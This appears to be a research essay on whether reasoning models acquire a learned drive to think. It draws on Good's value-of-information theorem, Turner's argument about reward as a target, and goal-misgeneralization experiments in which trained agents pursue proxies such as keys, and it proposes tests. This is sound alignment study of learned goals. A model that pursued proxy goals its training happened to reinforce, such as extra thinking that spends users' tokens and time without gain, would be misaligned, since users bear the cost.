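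Cutting a model off may not stop it from reasoning. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested stopping methods on five models and found cases in which a model kept reasoning after it was forced to stop. If a model with a budget of 1,000 tokens uses another 2,000 to reason in its answer, the experiment will make short budgets look better than they are. The experimenter would have to limit the answer too, or count its tokens.

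The experiment would also need many runs. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 53% on a single problem, by the usual statistical standards, would take roughly 4,400 runs at each budget. Detecting a rise of 15 points would take about 170. Pooling many problems reduces the number of runs needed per problem, but it hides which problems benefit from more thinking.

A test of gain-based stopping needs those differences. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time with 4,000 tokens, and doubling the budget raises its success rate to 60% on the first but leaves it at 30% on the second. The experimenter could then run the model on both without a set budget. If it wrote about the same amount on each, it would be following difficulty, and if it wrote more on the first, it would be responding to something closer to the expected gain. The experimenter could extend the test to single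 attempts by interrupting them, as Qu and colleagues do in training, then sampling many continuations from the same unfinished chain and checking whether the model tends to stop where continuing would add little to its chance of success. To test for weighing, the experimenter would keep the problems the same, state a price per token or a number of points in the prompt, and see whether the length changes most on the problems where more thinking helps.

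## Is longer thinking evidence of a trained drive to think?

A drive to think would be a learned disposition to seek further thinking for its own sake. Reasoning models write more as training goes on and often continue when they have nothing left to gain, which raises the question of whether training has given them such a drive. The argument that it has starts from a theorem that a rational agent accepts free information before it decides. Thinking supplies something like information, and the theorem extends to it under extra conditions, so almost any goal gives an agent a reason to think when thinking takes little time or compute. The next step is a conjecture that if training rewards thinking often enough, a model may come to value it even where it is useless.

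### Why free information is worth having

I. J. Good, whose proposal for controlling chess search came up earlier, proved the theorem in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces forerunners back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. An agent has to choose an act, and the result depends on which of several hypotheses is true. If $P(H_i)$ is the probability of hypothesis $i$ and $u_{ij}$ is the value of act $j$ when that hypothesis is true, choosing now is worth

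$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

Suppose the agent can first make a free observation with possible results $E_k$. Observing and then choosing is worth

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The only real difference is that the agent now picks the best act for each result, where before it had to pick one act for all of them. This can't do worse on average, and it does strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result.

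For example, suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and a check that carries no penalty names the right answer 80% of the time. Answering now succeeds 60% of the time, and following the check succeeds 80% of the time. If A had started at 90%, the check would not change the model's answer, because A would still be more likely even if the check named B. In that case, the theorem implies only that checking does no harm.

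In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The observation must be free and must not spoil the thing observed, as lighting a match to see whether it is dry would. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the usual statement of the conclusion clearly false and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. The philosopher Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply, which is that apparent exceptions hide a cost of learning. For reasoning models, the costs are mostly obvious, since someone pays for the tokens and waits for the answer.

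### From information to thinking

The ideal agent in Good's proof has nothing to learn by thinking, because it already knows everything that follows from its evidence. Skyrms extends the theorem to agents that can change their beliefs by thought alone, provided they satisfy

$$P(q \mid P_{\text{final}} = p^*) = p^*(q)$$

Here $P$ is the agent's present probability, $P_{\text{final}}$ is the set of probabilities it will have after thinking, $p^*$ is one possible set of those probabilities, and $q$ is any claim about the world. The condition means that if the agent learned now that thinking would leave it 90% sure of an answer, it would be 90% sure before doing the thinking. An agent that satisfies the condition trusts its own future thinking, and it never expects to do worse by thinking before it decides, provided the thinking uses no time or other resources.

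Ulysses fails the condition because he expects the sirens' song to make him stop fearing the rocks without making them any less dangerous, so he has himself tied to the mast. A language model can be in a similar position. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate at counting two fruits the longer it thought about the distracting numbers around them. A model that predicted this decline in its own accuracy would have reason not to think further about such questions, even if the tokens were free.

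The theorem also doesn't justify accepting every offer of free information. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more information and postpone its decision. If it does so every time, it never acts. The theorem compares deciding now with learning something and then deciding, so it doesn't cover a policy that may never reach a decision. In training with a length cap, a model that always made one more check would run out of tokens and get no reward, even if each check seemed sensible by itself.

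Even when all the theorem's conditions hold, thinking is valuable only because it might change the decision. An agent that followed the theorem would spend no effort on thinking that couldn't change it. The analogy therefore supports valuing thinking only as a means to better decisions. If models value thinking as an end in itself, the explanation has to come from their training.

### From useful to valued

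Rewarding right answers seems to push a model towards thinking in general. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with its thinking mode on or off. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 256 questions and scored them by correctness alone. After a single GRPO step, the model's activations had shifted towards thinking mode. Reinforcing right answers and penalizing wrong ones both contributed to the shift.

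This could happen because of how answers are scored within a group. A wrong answer had an advantage of −0.45 if only one answer in its group was right, and −1.79 if all the others were right. If the wrong answers to hard questions contain the most thinking, training discourages those answers least. A single step is a small change, though, and a shift in activations doesn't show that the model seeks anything.

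Researchers disagree about when reinforced behaviour becomes a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning will generally not come to pursue reward itself. Reward makes some actions more likely in some situations, and what the agent ends up pursuing depends on those changes. Turner expects this to be something that accompanied reward in training. For example, if a human presses a reward button whenever a robot throws away trash, he expects the robot to care more about trash in the can than about the button.

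Thinking accompanied reward on hard questions, so on Turner's view training could have produced a drive to think. But such a drive is hard to infer because, as Turner points out, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness. Right answers, useful checks, familiar phrases and long chains of thought all accompanied reward in a reasoning model's training, so that history doesn't show that the model came to value thinking in particular. Turner also says that he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model that has already learned from text.

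*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If this is true of reasoning models, they are less likely to have a drive to think, because a model that pursues reward has reason to think only as far as thinking helps to earn it. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states that an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes the agent. A drive to think would be a goal in the first sense, so the evidence for it has to come from what the model does after training, and not just from the fact that thinking raised reward during training.

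The closest precedent for a means turning into an end comes from video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes where opening a chest earned a reward and required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When tested in mazes with plenty of keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. In another game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

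These agents still navigated new mazes and obstacles competently to reach the wrong thing, which is the reason for speaking of a goal. The corresponding evidence for a drive to think would be a model that found new ways to keep thinking when the usual way was blocked. Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models sometimes kept reasoning after a program had forced them to stop looks a little like this. A simpler explanation is that the program cut off an unfinished argument, and the most likely text to come next was the rest of it.

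### A means, a habit or an end

Three hypotheses could account for long chains of thought. The model may think longer when it expects that to improve its answer. It may have a habit of thinking at length, formed on problems where thinking helped and triggered by anything similar. Or it may value thinking for its own sake. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a model in a situation it was not trained on.

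| Situation | Means | Habit | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token has a stated price | Writes less, mostly where thinking gains little | Writes about as much as before | Writes less, but pays for some thinking that gains nothing |
| Thinking is free and useless | Has no reason to continue or to stop | Continues if the question resembles ones where thinking paid | Continues on any kind of question |
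| Thinking lowers accuracy | Stops | Continues if the question has the right cues | Continues if the loss is small |
| The model can buy more thinking | Buys when the expected gain exceeds the price | Has no settled response to an unfamiliar offer | Buys even when told it can't help, if the price is low |

On ordinary problems, a drive is very hard to distinguish from a means. Suppose a model attaches a value $\lambda$ to each block of thinking in addition to the value of a right answer. It will continue as long as

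$$\text{expected gain} + \lambda > \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the price of the block. With $\kappa$ at 0.03 and $\lambda$ at 0.015, it behaves exactly like a model that cares only about right answers and pays 0.015. On the hard problem used earlier, both would write the fourth block, which gains 0.02, and an observer who saw only the chains could not tell them apart. The difference appears when the gain is known to be zero. The model that cares only about right answers then buys nothing at any price, while the other buys whenever a block costs less than 0.015.

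If tokens carry no penalty ($\kappa = 0$), a model with any steady drive to think ($\lambda > 0$), however small, should keep adding blocks after the answer is certain, until it risks running into the length cap. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no length penalty in training, yet its correct responses to MATH questions were on average far shorter than its cap. This rules out the simplest version, a steady drive, but not a drive that fades after a while or competes with a habit of finishing.

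### Habit fits most of the evidence

Wu and colleagues found that answers grew longer even on questions the model had already solved every time. The model had nothing to gain on those questions, so using thinking as a means to correct answers doesn't explain the growth. A habit would explain it, and valuing thinking as an end could too. But other findings suggest a habit triggered by cues. Models overcomplicated a trivial question that Gema and colleagues had worded like a famous paradox, and the brevity that DeepScaleR learned on mathematics didn't carry over to simple programming tasks. A model that valued thinking for its own sake should be less sensitive to wording and subject.

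On the visual puzzles that Wang analysed, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, and at equal length they contained more words such as "wait". This also suggests a habit of continuing when in doubt rather than a drive to think for its own sake. Such a drive would give a model no reason to write more when an attempt is going badly, since it could go on thinking just as easily after reaching a right answer. However, the pattern would also fit a model that used thinking as a means to an answer and was not penalised for using more tokens. The finding is not firm, because there was only one attempt per model and puzzle.

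People working on the same puzzles come closer to using thinking as a means to an end when time matters. Wang estimates that their successful attempts were about 38% longer than their failed ones on the hardest puzzles, and about 14% longer on the easiest quarter. If the failures were shorter because people gave up, they gave up soonest, relative to their successful attempts, on the hardest puzzles, where more work was least likely to succeed.

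The exams with a shared token budget are evidence against the view that thinking is a finely tuned means to an end. Models' effort on a question was barely related to its point value, and Fan and colleagues found that the order in which models took the questions was also nearly unrelated to points, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.03. These results don't support the drive hypothesis either, because a model that uses its whole budget does the same amount of thinking however it divides the tokens. Even a model with a drive to think would have no reason to neglect the valuable questions. Working on whatever question comes next looks more like a habit carried over from training on one question at a time.

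Shorter chains after training with a length penalty don't distinguish the three hypotheses, because a model that uses thinking as a means learns to account for the penalty, and repeated penalties can also wear away a habit or a taste for thinking. Wu and colleagues altered only a tiny fraction of answers in training, yet the model's choice of when to write words such as "wait" quickly became almost fixed, so they had to add a correction to keep it exploring. This shows that the disposition was easy to change, but not which kind it was. It would be more informative to state a length penalty in the prompt of a model that had never trained with one. A model that used thinking as a means should respond to it at once.

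### When a model can decline to think

Some developers train a model to choose between thinking and answering directly. A model with a strong drive to think should prefer thinking. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) first taught a model to answer any question either way, then applied reinforcement learning. But the model soon stopped thinking altogether, even on complex questions.

This collapse counts against a drive to think that is robust to training, though less than it may seem. It doesn't favour the hypothesis that the model used thinking as a means either, because such a model should have kept thinking on complex questions. The training formula may have caused the collapse. Under a version of GRPO that divides by length, each token in a correct 50-token answer gets 40 times as much credit as each token in a correct 2,000-token answer, and this includes the token that selects answering without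 thinking. The researchers then trained that token with a separate signal.

Models can also collapse into always thinking. *Ada-RS* (2026) notes that training for selective thinking needs careful tuning to avoid both this outcome and models that never think. Kassenaar and colleagues explain why such choices are unstable. If one mode earns slightly more reward, training makes the model sample it more often, which reinforces it further until the alternatives disappear. A tiny difference in reward can therefore produce a model that thinks about everything, and someone who didn't know how it was trained might well suspect a drive to think.

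*Switch-Reasoner* (2026) makes the choice to think easier to observe. A model that works with images and text either answers at once or calls a "thinking tool" that makes it reason before answering. Experimenters can count these calls. But the model learns whether to call the tool through reinforcement learning, so the calls reflect what that training rewarded. A better test would offer the tool to a model that had never trained with it and attach a penalty to each call.

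### Paying for more thinking

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an ordinary reasoning model would give something up to think longer. Several studies come close, but in each of them someone else makes the choice, the model has been trained on that choice, or the choice is about something other than extra thinking.

In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent's deliberation and its work draw on one budget. Each cycle uses some calls to a controller, which decides what to do, and some calls to workers, which do it:

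$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t - w_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the number of calls left at the start of cycle $t$, and $c_t$ and $w_t$ are the calls to the controller and the workers. With an illustrative budget of 30 calls and two worker calls per cycle, an agent that deliberates for four calls per cycle gets five cycles, while one that deliberates for one call gets ten. Longer deliberation therefore uses calls that the agent could have used for more cycles. But the main comparison is between two designs, one with separate deliberation stages and one that picks each action in a single turn. It measures which design works better, and the designers largely fixed how much each one deliberates.

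Thinking also has a price when models offer effort settings, but the user chooses the setting and pays for it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that every setting solved, and that higher effort frequently failed on tasks that lower effort had solved. Starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a verified failure did at least as well as always using the highest, though this policy benefits from repeated attempts as well as extra effort. If models chose their own settings, one that used thinking as a means to an end could follow the same policy, while one with a drive to think would start too high.

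Research on search tools is closer to Good's original subject because models that use them acquire information from outside. The survey *From Search to Decision* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing uncertainty, deciding to look something up, and judging whether the lookup is worthwhile. According to the survey, the decision should depend on the lookup's expected benefit and the resources it would use, "not merely task difficulty". The same standard would suit decisions about how long to think. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained to skip problems did make a choice about its own thinking, but they had taught it to make that choice.

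A design from *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) could help to show whether a model treats thinking as an end or thinks at length out of habit. The study showed models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to pick one task from each pair and do it. It recorded each choice and stopped the model before it began the task. An experimenter could pair tasks that earn the same points and are equally likely to succeed, but need different amounts of thinking. A habit of writing long chains would not operate before the choice, so a reliable preference for the longer task would be some evidence that the model treats thinking as an end. The model would have to know which task was longer, and the results of *TRIAGE* suggest that the experimenter should tell it.

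A more direct test would be to sell the model useless thinking. The experimenter tells the model that its answer is right and will earn 10 points, and that it may buy blocks of 1,000 thinking tokens for 0.1 points each, though the extra thinking can't change the answer. A model that treats thinking only as a means should buy none, while one that values thinking for its own sake should buy some, but less as the price rises. A model might also buy thinking because prompts usually expect it to use what they provide, so the experimenter should also sell something equally useless at the same price, such as blocks of text to copy. Buying more thinking than copying would suggest that the model values thinking in particular. To find out whether reinforcement learning produced that preference, the experimenter would make the same offers to a version of the model saved before that training.
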